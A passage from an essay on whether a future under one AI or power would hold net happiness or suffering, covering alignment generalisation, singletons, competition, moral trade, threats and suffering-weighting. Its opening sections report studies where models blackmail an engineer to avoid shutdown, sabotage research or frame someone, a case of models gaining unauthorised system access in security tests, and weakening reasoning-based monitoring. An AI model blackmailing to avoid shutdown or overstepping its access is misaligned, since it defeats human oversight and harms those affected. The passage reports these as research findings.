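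The examples in that exchange partly support each side. A system that was supposed to identify tumours learned to identify rulers instead, which its trainers didn't want, but a ruler is an ordinary human concept. The commenter suspected that the goals of more complex systems would be harder to interpret, but admitted having no strong evidence for this. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a theory of why current training tends to create human-like AIs. If the theory is right, alien goals are less likely. But human-like goals are also what lead to near misses, which matters for the balance of happiness and suffering. Another commenter noted that if developers only just fail to align an AI, it is more likely to keep some human values, which is reassuring if those values include concern about suffering.

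One commenter argued that almost no competent human wants humanity to die out, whereas an AI might kill everyone as a side effect. Another replied that Hitler might have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced anyone with whatever he preferred. In either case, the balance of happiness and suffering would depend mostly on how the minds that came afterwards felt.

Davidson's claim about monitoring looks weaker than it did in early 2025. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports growing concern at Anthropic that people will no longer be able to catch problems by reading a model's written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team now gives more priority to inspecting models' internal activity directly, but developers can no longer assume that an AI's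 thoughts are easier to read than a person's.

### How far current models' values carry over

The best evidence about whether training gives an AI good values is how it behaves in situations its training didn't cover. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional dilemmas in which a model could do something clearly wrong to reach its goal. In one, a model learns that the engineer about to shut it down is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In the others, a model could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

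The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas very similar to those in the test. This reduced its rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much training data it fell to about 1%. They then tried less similar examples, in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. This worked just as well with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and the model also did better on a broader test of its behaviour.

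In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. They conclude that teaching a model why some actions are better can be more effective than just showing it good actions. This supports Davidson's hope that an AI could apply its good values in new situations.

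The same work contains less hopeful findings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone after direct training on similar dilemmas, but it still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from that training. Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, so some of its good behaviour may have depended on the Claude character. Models also gave different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. If a model's kindness depends on the role it thinks it is playing, a change as large as becoming ruler of the world might remove it.

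Research since then has been mixed. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, found that removing examples of bad behaviour from a model's training data often has surprisingly little effect. A "student" model learns partly by imitating answers written by a "teacher" model. For some prompts, dropping the teacher's answers didn't stop the student from learning to blackmail, but replacing them with a different teacher's answers did. Developers can therefore pass on a trait without being able to find the examples that carry it.

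On the other side, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to correct ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on tests the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times as large. OpenAI reported that rewarding a model for traits such as truthfulness improved its behaviour quite broadly. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced this with one open model but got much weaker results with others, perhaps because their training data wasn't good enough or the newer models had less room to improve.

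Real incidents are a harder test than fictional dilemmas. In 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, after their developers had turned off some safeguards for the tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to poor security, but also to motivated reasoning by the models and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. That willingness is especially worrying in an AI in control. Egg farmers harm hens in pursuit of a narrow task, and an AI that treated its workers the same way could cause suffering on a vastly greater scale.

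Some people who know these models well would still consider trusting one over a person. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025), who works on alignment at Anthropic, compares what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection with what a typical human would want. Hubinger calls it a close call and would probably pick Claude, but remains very worried about future models. In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter guessed from simulated scenarios that Claude is more altruistic than the typical Westerner, while most other models are about the same or slightly worse. However, a model has no money to lose, so it can easily be generous.

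No test has reproduced the position of an AI with supreme power. The models in these studies were assistants that their developers could retrain or replace, while an AI in control would answer to nobody. It would also probably be far more capable than any model tested so far, and it might reflect on its values for thousands of years, with results as hard to predict as if a human did the same. If it had seized power against its makers' wishes, the success of alignment training in other models would be especially weak evidence about it, because its own training would have failed in at least one important way.

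The tests also leave out most of the behaviour that would determine total happiness and suffering. A model's refusal to blackmail an engineer shows some respect for a human being, but gives little indication of how it would treat a hen, a simulated person or one of its own subprograms. An AI in control could be honest and considerate towards all 8 billion people and still run a trillion worker minds per star without checking whether they suffer.

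## Many competing powers instead of one controller

An AI that runs a trillion workers per star without checking whether they suffer is dangerous partly because nobody can stop it. If many governments, companies and AIs shared the galaxy, some might care about those workers and try to help them. But a power that spent resources on its workers' wellbeing might lose ground to rivals that didn't. Whether a single dominant power makes happiness more likely depends on how competition changes the powers involved, and on whether powers with different values can strike bargains.

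### What a singleton could prevent

Bostrom thinks the main advantage of a singleton is that it could solve problems that independent powers may be unable to solve. It could end arms races, which use up resources even when no war follows. It could stop one state or elite from using a sudden technological lead to take everything, although this might itself create a singleton. It could also prevent a wasteful race to settle space, and keep evolution from turning people into something nobody wanted. The last two problems matter most for total happiness and suffering, because they would affect nearly all of settled space.

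The idea of a wasteful space race comes from Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. In Hanson's model, a colony grows at a star for a while and then launches "seeds", ships that found new colonies elsewhere. Whoever arrives first gets the star, since it is hard to see how anyone could enforce property rights against ships travelling near the speed of light. At the edge of settled space, where every star is still free, each colony produces on average

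> G = N ÷ A

new colonies, where N is the number of seeds it launches and A is the number that must set out for one to arrive.

If a colony launches 1,000 seeds and one in 500 arrives, two succeed and G is 2. Its descendants can give up some of that growth for speed, by launching earlier with fewer seeds or by flying faster and losing more on the way. Those who do pull ahead and take the next stars. Descendants keep trading growth for speed until G falls to 1 at the frontier, where all the spare growth goes into speed and anyone who stops to enjoy life falls behind.

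Such a race would mostly waste resources. Hanson expects few colonists to stay far behind the frontier, and those few to be in a hurry to leave, so there might be little experience of any kind. Suffering could still outweigh happiness if the seeds carried minds that suffered when the seeds failed. Hundreds would fail for each one that succeeded, much as most young die early in fish species that produce thousands of them.

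In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) models settlers whose behaviour depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. The model assumes that settlers' values vary or can change, that colonies act independently, and that the race lasts long enough for the fastest to dominate. Hanson grants that other assumptions are also reasonable.

A civilisation can also compete without becoming like its rivals. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, traces this idea to Carl Shulman. A civilisation that wants happy people can race as hard as anyone else and start making people happy once the race is over. Its ships only have to carry some extra instructions. If these slowed them by one part in a trillion, they would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after travelling 10 billion light-years. Over an infinite distance even that handicap would lose the race, but the expansion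 of the universe puts all but the nearer galaxies out of reach.

This seems a strong reply to the claim that racers must win everything. It does require patience, and the instructions have to survive billions of years of copying, though computers can correct copying errors far better than animals can. Settled stars also have to be easy to defend, because if later fleets could conquer them, their owners would have to keep spending on weapons.

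### Minds that competition might produce

Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Farming is the main historical example. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves.

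Farming may have made the average life worse, but that doesn't mean it lowered total happiness. A million foragers at +10 each have 10 million units of happiness, while 100 million farmers at +1 each have 100 million. If the farmers are at −1 instead, their total is −100 million. The farmers could win the land in either case, because winning depended on their numbers rather than their happiness.

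Digital minds could evolve much faster, because their owners could copy the most productive ones and alter the rest. Assadi suggests that such minds might come to feel more joy in their work, or more fear of doing it badly. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* discusses bleaker possibilities, including minds that give up play and leisure because these don't help them compete, and minds that lose consciousness for the same reason. A world of unconscious workers would lose nearly all of the future's potential value but contain no suffering, while a world of workers driven by fear could contain far more suffering than happiness.

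A singleton could avoid both by changing incentives. For example, it might tax overwork or give extra resources to minds that enjoy themselves. Bostrom calls this reshaping the population's "fitness function", the rule that determines which traits spread.

Life today may make competition look weaker than it is. Most people live well above subsistence, so they can keep habits that don't help them compete, and technology changes too quickly for the most competitive way of life to spread everywhere before conditions change again. Assadi thinks both conditions could end. If a given stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, population growth could eventually bring people back to subsistence.

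Assadi considers three ways to escape: a world government, strong coordination between independent powers, or a strong advantage for defenders, which would let a group ignore its competitors. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these, its probability is at least

> P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage)

where each probability assumes that the earlier escapes have failed. For someone who puts the first number at 40% and each of the others at 50%, the lower bound is 10%. Assadi's aim is to show that someone has to be very confident about at least one escape to dismiss the possibility. How good or bad such a future would be is a question Assadi leaves open, and joyful workers would make it a good one by the standard of net experience.

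### What a bad singleton lacks

Bostrom's case against a singleton is that everything depends on one power. When one state among many adopts a ruinous system, others may overtake it or intervene. People can leave, better technology can arrive from abroad, and reformers can point to a neighbour that does things differently. A bad singleton would have no other states to provide these checks. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who adds that the rulers of a global totalitarian state would have no direct evidence that anything better was possible. A ban on all change would make an ordinary dictatorship fall behind other states, but global rulers could impose one without that risk.

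These protections work poorly for some victims. Hens can't emigrate, and neither can a worker mind whose owner controls the hardware it runs on. Competition among egg producers has not eliminated cages, and campaigners want import rules partly because cheaper foreign eggs would otherwise undercut reform. For such beings, having many powers is valuable mostly because one of them might set a better example.

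Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it. These societies would provide examples of different ways to live and perhaps places to move to, but only as long as the controller allowed it.

Lock-in can also happen without a singleton. Besides a global concentration of power, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists AI-enforced institutions, the settlement of space, the first immortal beings and the design of new kinds of beings as developments that could have extremely persistent effects. A treaty that permanently divided the galaxies among fifty governments would lock in fifty sets of values. If one of those governments were a cruel dictatorship, the treaty would protect its rule over its share.

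In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, William MacAskill estimates that the variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* accepts that events this century could have lasting effects, but objects that MacAskill gives no evidence that they would change the expected value predictably. For example, if totals of +100 and −100 are equally likely, a coin toss that locks in one of them removes all the uncertainty, but the expected total before the toss is still zero. To raise it, people would need to know which institutions lead to the +100.

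The period in which many powers compete might last only a few years if the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly all human work) became a world government. According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), this could happen without anyone having planned it. If the project's systems quickly improved themselves, it could disarm other powers and stop them from building their own. Forethought regards this as only one possibility, and a private company is the least likely to manage it, since its government could take control first.

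### Whether competition rewards patience

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2013 that long competition need not leave only the selfish, though many people expect it to. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has as much reason to survive and gather resources as someone who wants to fill it with copies of themselves. If both plan ahead equally well, competition gives neither an advantage. Christiano thinks evolution produced selfish animals because animals don't plan far enough ahead and can't choose their children's values. Machines might be able to do both.

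Christiano thinks competition favours patient people. Suppose everybody earns 5% a year on their wealth. Most people spend four-fifths of the return, so their wealth grows by 1% a year, while a patient minority spends one-fifth and its wealth grows by 4%. If the minority starts with 1% of all wealth, it will own half after about 160 years. People who care about others have reasons to save for those who will live later, so their share of wealth should grow too.

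Forethought accepts that altruists may save more, and perhaps have more children, but points out that people with almost any aim can be patient, including someone who wants to own galaxies in a million years or spread a misguided creed. The patient group's share of wealth might also grow too slowly. In the example, the patient minority has only about 2.4% of all wealth after 30 years, so if the major decisions come that early and then persist, patience will have made little difference.

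Christiano expects altruists to be responsible for most of the future's value even if they control only 1% of resources. Selfish people have little reason to create large new populations, or to make sure those populations have temperaments that let them be happy. They might fill the world with automation that feels nothing, or with minds that crave survival but experience no joy.

That is plausible as a claim about who creates the happiness, but the total could still be negative because the people who control the other 99% of resources might do harm. If the altruists produce one unit of happiness per unit of resources, the total stays above zero only if everyone else averages less than about 0.01 units of net suffering per unit of resources.

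### When fanatics grow faster

Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, breaks Christiano's argument into three premises: the people who care most about the long-term future will have the most influence over it, their values will be only modestly worse than Christiano's own, and if both are true, the future will be good. Crawford doubts all three but concentrates on the second, pointing out that religious fundamentalists, Nazis and Maoists also care a great deal about the future.

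Crawford models the spread of values with the replicator equation, which biologists and game theorists use to describe how groups grow and shrink within a population:

> dx/dt = x(f − f̄)

Here x is a group's share of the population, f is the rate at which the group spreads, and f̄ is the average rate across the population. A group's share rises only while the group spreads faster than average.

With two groups, the result supports Christiano's view. If altruists start at 1% and spread at a rate of 1.5, while people who think only of the short term spread at 1, altruists make up about 60% of the population after ten steps and eventually nearly all of it. A step might be a year or a decade, depending on how fast values spread.

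Crawford then adds fanatics who start at 0.2% and spread at 1.8. The equation gives these shares:

| Step | Altruists | Fanatics | Short-term thinkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| 4 | 7% | 4% | 89% |
| 8 | 20% | 44% | 36% |
| 12 | 12% | 85% | 3% |
| 16 | 4% | 96% | 0.1% |

At the start the average rate is only 1.007, because nearly everyone belongs to the slowest group, so the altruists' share grows quickly. But the fanatics' growth pushes up the average. When it reaches 1.5, soon after the eighth step, the altruists stop gaining. Their share peaks just above 20%, when the fanatics already make up half the population, and then falls towards zero.

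The outcome follows from the rates that Crawford chose, and Crawford admits that no fanatical group is likely to stay ahead for ever. In a second example, ten fanatical groups take turns in the lead. Each starts at 9.5% of the population and spreads at 2 during its turn and at 0.8 otherwise, while altruists start at 5% and always spread at 1.5. Some fanatical group is always growing faster than the altruists, but each averages only 0.92 over a full cycle, so by the time all ten have had a turn, the altruists make up more than nine-tenths of the population.

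History gives mixed evidence on whether altruists or fanatics spread faster over the long run. Crawford thinks impartial concern for others has a natural appeal in peaceful and prosperous times, but fanatical movements have grown rapidly in frightening times, when people want a simple story and a group to belong to. Influence also depends on more than numbers. Altruists may reason better and cooperate more easily, but fanatics are more willing to seize power and silence opponents.

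Lock-in could stop the process at any step. If it came when the altruists and fanatics were equal in number, a little after the fifth step, each would make up about 11% of the population. Crawford expects altruists to be slow to lock anything in, because they worry about unforeseen consequences and about whether their own values are right. People who care only about the short term may have fewer scruples. Someone who reshapes a country's institutions for personal gain can affect the distant future without thinking about it.

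Crawford concludes that nobody has a principled way to put a precise probability on the future being good. That seems fair, since the rates in the model are invented and the real ones may be impossible to estimate centuries ahead. But "good" here means good by the standards of someone who shares Christiano's values, and a future that belonged to fanatics would not meet those standards even if everyone in it was happy. Fanatics who covered the galaxy in temples would waste it, but suffering would exceed happiness only if their creed or their treatment of workers caused enough of it to outweigh their followers' happiness.

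### Trade between moral views

If no group wins outright, groups with different values can bargain. Forethought calls an exchange "moral trade" when at least one side takes part to make the world better by its own standards. If Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, Bob can agree to start recycling if Annie stops littering, and both will think the world has improved.

The same could happen with galaxies. Most people might want a common-sense utopia, where people live happily and freely in familiar places. A smaller group might want as much total welfare as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave every other accessible galaxy to the minority, since the majority cares more about having a good home than about quantity. Each group would then get a future close to the best possible by its own standards, and both parts of the universe would contain far more happiness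 than suffering.

Trade achieves much less when both sides want as much as possible of everything. Forethought's example is two people who value worship above all else but believe in different gods. Each agrees with the other more than with an environmentalist, but would gain more from a deal with the environmentalist, because nobody can worship two rival gods at once.

The trades that most improve net experience may be those that prevent incidental suffering. Suppose 100 powers each have one unit of resources. Ninety-nine don't care about their workers, and each causes 0.02 units of suffering. The remaining power cares about all feeling beings and can turn its whole unit into one unit of happiness. A painless design for the workers would use 0.005 units of each of the other powers' resources, or 0.495 altogether. The caring power offers them a total of 0.6 units to adopt it, and they accept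 because this is more than they would use.

| Arrangement | Happiness | Suffering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the 100, chosen by lot, rules everything (expected values) | 1 | 1.98 | −0.98 |
| All 100 keep their share and don't trade | 1 | 1.98 | −0.98 |
| All 100 keep their share and trade | 0.4 | 0 | +0.4 |

Dividing power doesn't by itself improve the expected total, because a 1% chance of controlling everything and a guaranteed 1% share give the caring power the same resources on average. The improvement comes from trade, and a single ruler has nobody to trade with. Trade is worthwhile with these numbers because preventing the suffering takes few resources. If the painless design required more than 0.02 units from each power, the caring power would do better to use its resources to create happiness instead of trading.

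When few people hold power, they may not include anyone who would give up a lot to prevent suffering. Suppose one person in a hundred would, and chance decides who holds power. A group of ten rulers then has only about a 10% chance of including such a person, a group of a hundred has a 63% chance, and a group of a thousand is almost certain to include one. If only one person in 10,000 cares that much, it takes 10,000 powerholders to reach 63%. This is part of why Forethought puts the best number of powerholders between ten thousand and a million. More diversity allows more trade, but it also makes conflict and coordination failures more likely.

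The minority would probably have to speak for most of those affected. In *AGI and World Government*, Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies to rule by one country, mainly to avoid autocracy. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented citizens multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while including all 8 billion people multiplies it by only another 80. But most of the beings who matter would have no vote in either case, because they are animals, digital minds or people who don't exist yet. If digital minds had equal votes, whoever copied them fastest could take over. Forethought therefore suggests fixing each country's share of the votes and treating the arrangement as temporary.

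People who share a goal may still need to coordinate to achieve it. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* considers people who care a little about shared moral aims but more about their own pleasures. Suppose a million such people each get one unit of satisfaction from a dollar spent on themselves and 0.00001 units from a dollar that anyone spends on relieving suffering. None of them will give a dollar alone, but if they all give one, each loses one unit and gains ten. A world government could collect that dollar as a tax, or people could agree to give it under a treaty that everyone trusted. Forethought tentatively favours spreading power fairly widely while improving people's ability to make such agreements, which would keep one of the main benefits of unified power without a single ruler.

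### Threats

Powers that can bargain can also threaten each other. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he refuses, the animals may suffer, and if he agrees, he loses resources he would have used to do good. Either way, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her.

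Threats may be the main way that a world of many powers could produce suffering on purpose. Very few people want to create vast numbers of victims as an end in itself, but anyone who wants someone else's resources and doesn't care how they get them could threaten to do so. Such threats work best against those who care most about suffering, so the minority that could buy better treatment for workers is also the most tempting target.

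In the example of the 100 powers, the caring power had 0.4 units left after trading for the painless design. If a rival extorts 0.3 of them, the total falls from +0.4 to +0.1, though nobody has suffered. If the caring power refuses and the rival carries out the threat, using half a unit of resources to create half a unit of suffering, the total falls to −0.1. That one threat would undo more than a third of the benefit of 99 successful trades and make the total negative again.

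Nobody knows how often powerful agents would carry out threats. They don't need to carry out a threat that works, and they have little reason to make threats that never work. The danger is that the two sides misjudge each other, or that one has bound itself in advance to carry out its threat. Superintelligent advisers might prevent such misjudgments, but the technology that makes promises binding could also make threats binding. Forethought notes that public research on the subject is very limited, partly because writing about threats could make them more likely.

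A secure singleton would have no rivals at home to threaten it. This is perhaps the best argument for unity, although Assadi notes that the problems of competition return whenever civilisations from different planets meet. Even a singleton that enforced only a few background rules could forbid such threats. Independent powers, however, would first have to agree to a ban, and Forethought doubts that such a legal system would necessarily be stable or acceptable to everyone, since those who expect to gain from threats would have to give them up.

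## How the weight given to suffering and published estimates affect the total

Two people can agree on how much pleasure and suffering a future civilisation would contain and still disagree about whether it would be good, because they give suffering different weights. A world with 99 units of pleasure and 1 unit of suffering has a value of +98 on the symmetric view, which counts equal amounts of the two equally. If suffering counts ten times as much as pleasure, the value is 99 minus 10, or +89. If it counts ninety-nine times as much, the value is 0. If added happiness counts for nothing, the value is −1.

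Net experience is +98 in every case, because moral weights don't change how anyone feels. If a controller produced this world, the optimist's prediction would be correct, but someone who held the last view would still wish the world had never existed.

### If added happiness counts for nothing

In philosophy, "the asymmetry" is the view that miserable lives make the world worse but happy lives don't make it better. Halstead's argument in *The asymmetry and the far future* implies that people who accept this view should worry enormously about the distant future, though they often use it to justify focusing on the present.

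The argument only works if suffering matters equally whenever it happens and adds up across people. If we instead discounted the future by 1% a year, agony in 2600 would count for about a fiftieth as much as equal agony in 2200, which is hard to justify. Adding suffering up across people means that a new life of misery is just as bad when a trillion others are already miserable.

Halstead then gives reasons to expect many bad lives. Higher incomes do little to cure depression, wild animals will probably keep starving, someone might create suffering machines, and other planets may contain suffering too. In a future of a million billion lives, a billion would be bad even if only one in a million went badly. If happy lives add no value to the total, nothing can offset the bad ones. Halstead regards this as a reason to reject the asymmetry, and doesn't predict that suffering will exceed pleasure.

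How the suffering is distributed also matters. Halstead defines a bad life as one that contains more suffering than pleasure. If 100 people share the pleasure and suffering of the first example equally, every life is happy, and the asymmetry gives the world a value of 0. The value drops to −1 only if the suffering falls on someone with no pleasure to offset it.

A commenter on Halstead's post describes a "greedy" version of the asymmetry, in which adding a mixture of happy and unhappy lives has zero value as long as their total welfare is positive. On this version, the world is worth 0 however its suffering is distributed, and the future is a concern only if its total is negative. Someone who holds this view would ask the same question as the optimist. They would be relieved by a positive answer, but would still value the future at zero.

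Halstead argues that the ordinary asymmetry does not necessarily make extinction desirable, because extinction could remove the people best placed to prevent later suffering, including suffering unrelated to humanity. Several commenters who give priority to suffering add that trying to cause extinction would be extremely uncooperative towards everyone with other values. They would rather reduce the suffering in whatever future we get.

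### Whether one terrible life could outweigh everything else

A person can value happy lives and still doubt that they make up for the very worst ones. In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) shows how two fairly plausible claims, listed here as steps 1 and 3, lead to this conclusion.

1. Some number of lives of constant torture, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
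2. Therefore a single tortured life is worse than any number of those slightly bad lives. If a million slightly bad lives were at least as bad as one tortured life, ten million billion of them would be at least as bad as ten billion tortured lives, which contradicts step 1.
3. However many wonderful lives we add to a world, adding enough slightly bad lives alongside them makes the outcome worse overall.
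4. By step 2, one tortured life is worse than that number of slightly bad lives.
5. Therefore adding one tortured life makes the world worse, however many wonderful lives we add with it.

The proof also assumes that we can compare any two populations, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to which option is better. Mogensen finds the first assumption the easiest to give up, but even without it, it still follows that ten billion tortured lives would outweigh any amount of happiness. Ten billion is only a billionth of a billionth of 10²⁸, one estimate Mogensen cites for the expected number of future people.

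Mogensen doesn't endorse the conclusion. Its most serious problem is that it seems to make the end of all sentient life desirable, since at least one terrible life is almost certain to occur. Someone could avoid this by giving the special weight only to lives so awful that perhaps nobody will ever live one. They could also point out that we can't decide what to do from a ranking of outcomes alone.

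People sometimes defend the conclusion with Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a joyful city whose happiness depends on the misery of one neglected child. Readers tend to sympathise with the citizens who walk away. Mogensen thinks they are reacting to the wrong of using a child for other people's benefit. To test this, Mogensen imagines a child in a distant country whose misery doesn't contribute to the city's happiness, but whose rescue would destroy the city. In this version, Mogensen no longer feels that the city's happiness is too little to justify leaving the child to suffer. Other philosophers report that their intuition doesn't change, so the story does little to resolve the disagreement.

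### Replies from defenders of symmetry

Symmetric utilitarians can reject step 1. If a tortured life has a value of −1,000,000 and a slightly bad life has a value of −0.001, then ten billion tortured lives are exactly as bad as 10¹⁹ slightly bad ones, and a larger number of slightly bad lives would be worse. Philosophers call this the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion. Many find it very hard to believe, but others see nothing repugnant about it. Mogensen suggests that the argument gives us some reason to accept it, because the alternatives are also hard to believe.

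Another response is to reject step 3 by supposing that some goods, such as autonomy or a meaningful life, are so important that no number of slightly bad lives could outweigh them. This could support optimism about the present. Mogensen cites estimates of 10,000 trillion ants and hundreds of trillions of bristlemouth fish. If their lives are slightly bad, simple addition might make the world's total negative, but on this view the best human lives would still outweigh them all. However, this view gives up the simple sum of pleasure and pain, so it is an awkward defence of a claim about net experience.

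Ordinary choices also seem to count against giving extreme suffering unlimited weight. People drive to the beach knowing that a crash could leave them in agony. If no amount of pleasure could make up for such agony, even a tiny risk of it would be a reason to stay at home. But drivers take most of that risk themselves and expect to enjoy the trip. The example is much weaker when one person suffers so that strangers can be happy, because the person who suffers gets nothing in return.

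In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, William MacAskill argues that any good reason to think that creating a miserable life is bad is also a reason to think that creating a flourishing one is good. Defenders of the asymmetry between the two cases reply that suffering is a problem for the person who has it, while someone who never exists doesn't miss being happy. This explains well why nobody owes it to a possible child to create them, but it is a less convincing reason to think that a joyful world is no better than an empty one.

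Ordinary opinion doesn't settle the weight either. In *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), the psychologist Lucius Caviola and colleagues asked people how many happy people it takes to make a population containing unhappy people better than no population. The average answer was at least three happy people for every unhappy one. In a pilot survey that asked participants to imagine pressing a button to create a new world in which ten people suffered, the median ratio was 100 to 1. The world of 99 units of pleasure and 1 of suffering would easily exceed the first ratio but fall just short of the second.

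People also hardly adjusted their answers for how intense the feelings were. On average, they thought 62% of a population had to experience the greatest bliss imaginable to make up for 38% who were very mildly unhappy. But they also thought 82% who were very mildly happy could make up for 18% who experienced the worst suffering imaginable. No fixed weight on suffering could produce both answers. The survey is therefore decent evidence that most people give suffering extra weight, but poor evidence of how much weight they give it.

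### How rare extremes can set the sign

Weights matter even more when we don't know which future we will get. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the future's total is 0, a 45% chance that it is +1, a 4% chance that it is +100, and a 1% chance that it is −100. Then:

> expected total = 0.5 × 0 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.04 × 100 + 0.01 × (−100) = +3.45

If the worst outcome is −500 instead of −100, the expected total falls to −0.55, even though the future still has a 49% chance of being positive and only a 1% chance of being negative. The two most likely outcomes together add only 0.45 to the expected total, while the +100 outcome adds 4 and the −500 outcome subtracts 5. The numbers are illustrative, but they show that rare, extreme outcomes can determine whether the expected total is positive or negative.

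Giving suffering more weight has the same effect as making the worst outcome worse. The next table uses the original four outcomes, with the simplifying assumption that only the −100 future contains suffering.

| Weight on suffering | Value of the worst outcome | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | +3.45 |
| 4 | −400 | +0.45 |
| 5 | −500 | −0.55 |
| 10 | −1,000 | −5.55 |
| 1, and added happiness counts for nothing | −100 | −1 |

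In this example, the expected value changes from positive to negative when suffering has 4.45 times as much weight as happiness. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, estimates that, given our uncertainty about morality, bads such as suffering should have about four to ten times as much weight as goods such as happiness. The expected value is slightly positive at the bottom of that range and clearly negative at the top.

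The assumption that the good futures contain no suffering also favours the optimist. Suppose the +100 future has 110 units of pleasure and 10 of suffering, and the +1 future has 2 of pleasure and 1 of suffering. If suffering counts five times as much as pleasure, these futures are worth +60 and −3, and the expected value of the gamble falls from −0.55 to −3.95. To apply an asymmetric view, we therefore need to know how much pleasure and how much suffering a future contains, not only the difference between them.

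On some views, no single weight applies to every case. Forethought considers views on which there is a limit to how good the future can be, and a happy civilisation around one star gets more than halfway to it. If we add up goods and bads separately, and bads count as much as goods, then one star's worth of suffering subtracts more than half of the maximum value. Civilisation might be able to reach about 10²² stars, but if it filled one with suffering and all the others with happiness, it would still achieve less than half of the possible value. Forethought considers it more plausible that there is no limit to how bad the future can be, in which case enough suffering would outweigh any amount of happiness.

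People who are unsure which view is right need some way to combine them. Forethought gives an example with three views. On all three, extinction has a value of 0 and the best feasible future has a value of +1. The worst feasible future has a value of −1 on two of them and −10,000 on the third. If someone finds the views equally likely and averages them, the worst future has a value of −3,334, so about a 1 in 3,300 chance of it would cancel out an otherwise certain best future. If they first rescale the views so that the distance from worst to best is the same on each, the chance would have to be about one in three. Forethought finds both methods implausible because their results depend on how much of the universe is within our reach, but the methods it prefers also lead to conflicting recommendations.

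### Published judgements

Brauner and Grosse-Holz based their positive expectation mainly on the likely preferences of future agents and did not calculate a total. Anthony DiGiovanni's 2021 reply, *A longtermist critique of "The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive"*, disputes their moral assumptions and their confidence in future agents. Someone who doubts that happiness can make up for extreme suffering will need much stronger evidence of good intentions to expect a positive total than someone who counts the two equally.

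An essay posted on the EA Forum in 2022 scored more than a dozen arguments about whether human expansion into space would be good. Arguments for a positive value included past moral progress and people's tendency to want good things, while those for a negative value included factory farming and the possibility of threats. The writer combined the scores in several ways. The total was highly negative about 30% of the time, slightly negative 40% and slightly positive 30%. The writer concluded that the expected value is not highly positive.

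These percentages describe how the result varied with the method, not the chance that the future will be bad. Suppose two arguments each score 4 in favour and one scores 6 against. Simple addition gives +2. If each extra point doubles an argument's strength, the total is 16 plus 16 minus 64, or −32. Many of the arguments also overlap, so a scorer could easily count the same evidence twice. The exercise helps show which considerations people have left out, but its numbers reflect only one person's intuitions.

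In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill was more optimistic that the total would be positive. He argued that people quite often do good for its own sake but very rarely do evil for its own sake, which makes the best futures much more likely than the worst. He thought the worst possible future would be more bad than the best would be good, but not by enough to outweigh this difference in likelihood. Even so, he put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it might be.

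Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* reports that MacAskill later revised this figure to nearly 10%, and then to 5–10% after analysing the arguments further. Moral trade was the main reason for optimism, while threats and concentrated power were reasons for caution. The figure is still a judgement rather than the result of a calculation.

Of these judgements, only the argument from the comment under Halstead's post is explicitly about a singleton. The others average over worlds with one ruler, a few powers or many. They are therefore hard to apply to a single controller, especially since much of MacAskill's revised optimism comes from trade, which needs more than one party. The experts' ten-year forecasts about digital minds don't provide an estimate for a single controller either.

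### Why 5–10% is not the chance of a positive future

On MacAskill's scale, extinction has a value of 0 and the best feasible future has a value of 1. "Best feasible" means better than 99.99% of the ways the future might go. A figure of 7% means that the average value of the possible futures, weighted by probability, is 0.07. Very different sets of possible futures can produce that average.

| Possible futures | Expected value | Chance of a positive value | Chance of a negative value |
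|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 0.07 | 0.07 | 100% | 0% |
| 7% chance of 1, otherwise 0 | 0.07 | 7% | 0% |
| 7.9% chance of 1, 90% chance of −0.01, otherwise 0 | 0.07 | 7.9% | 90% |

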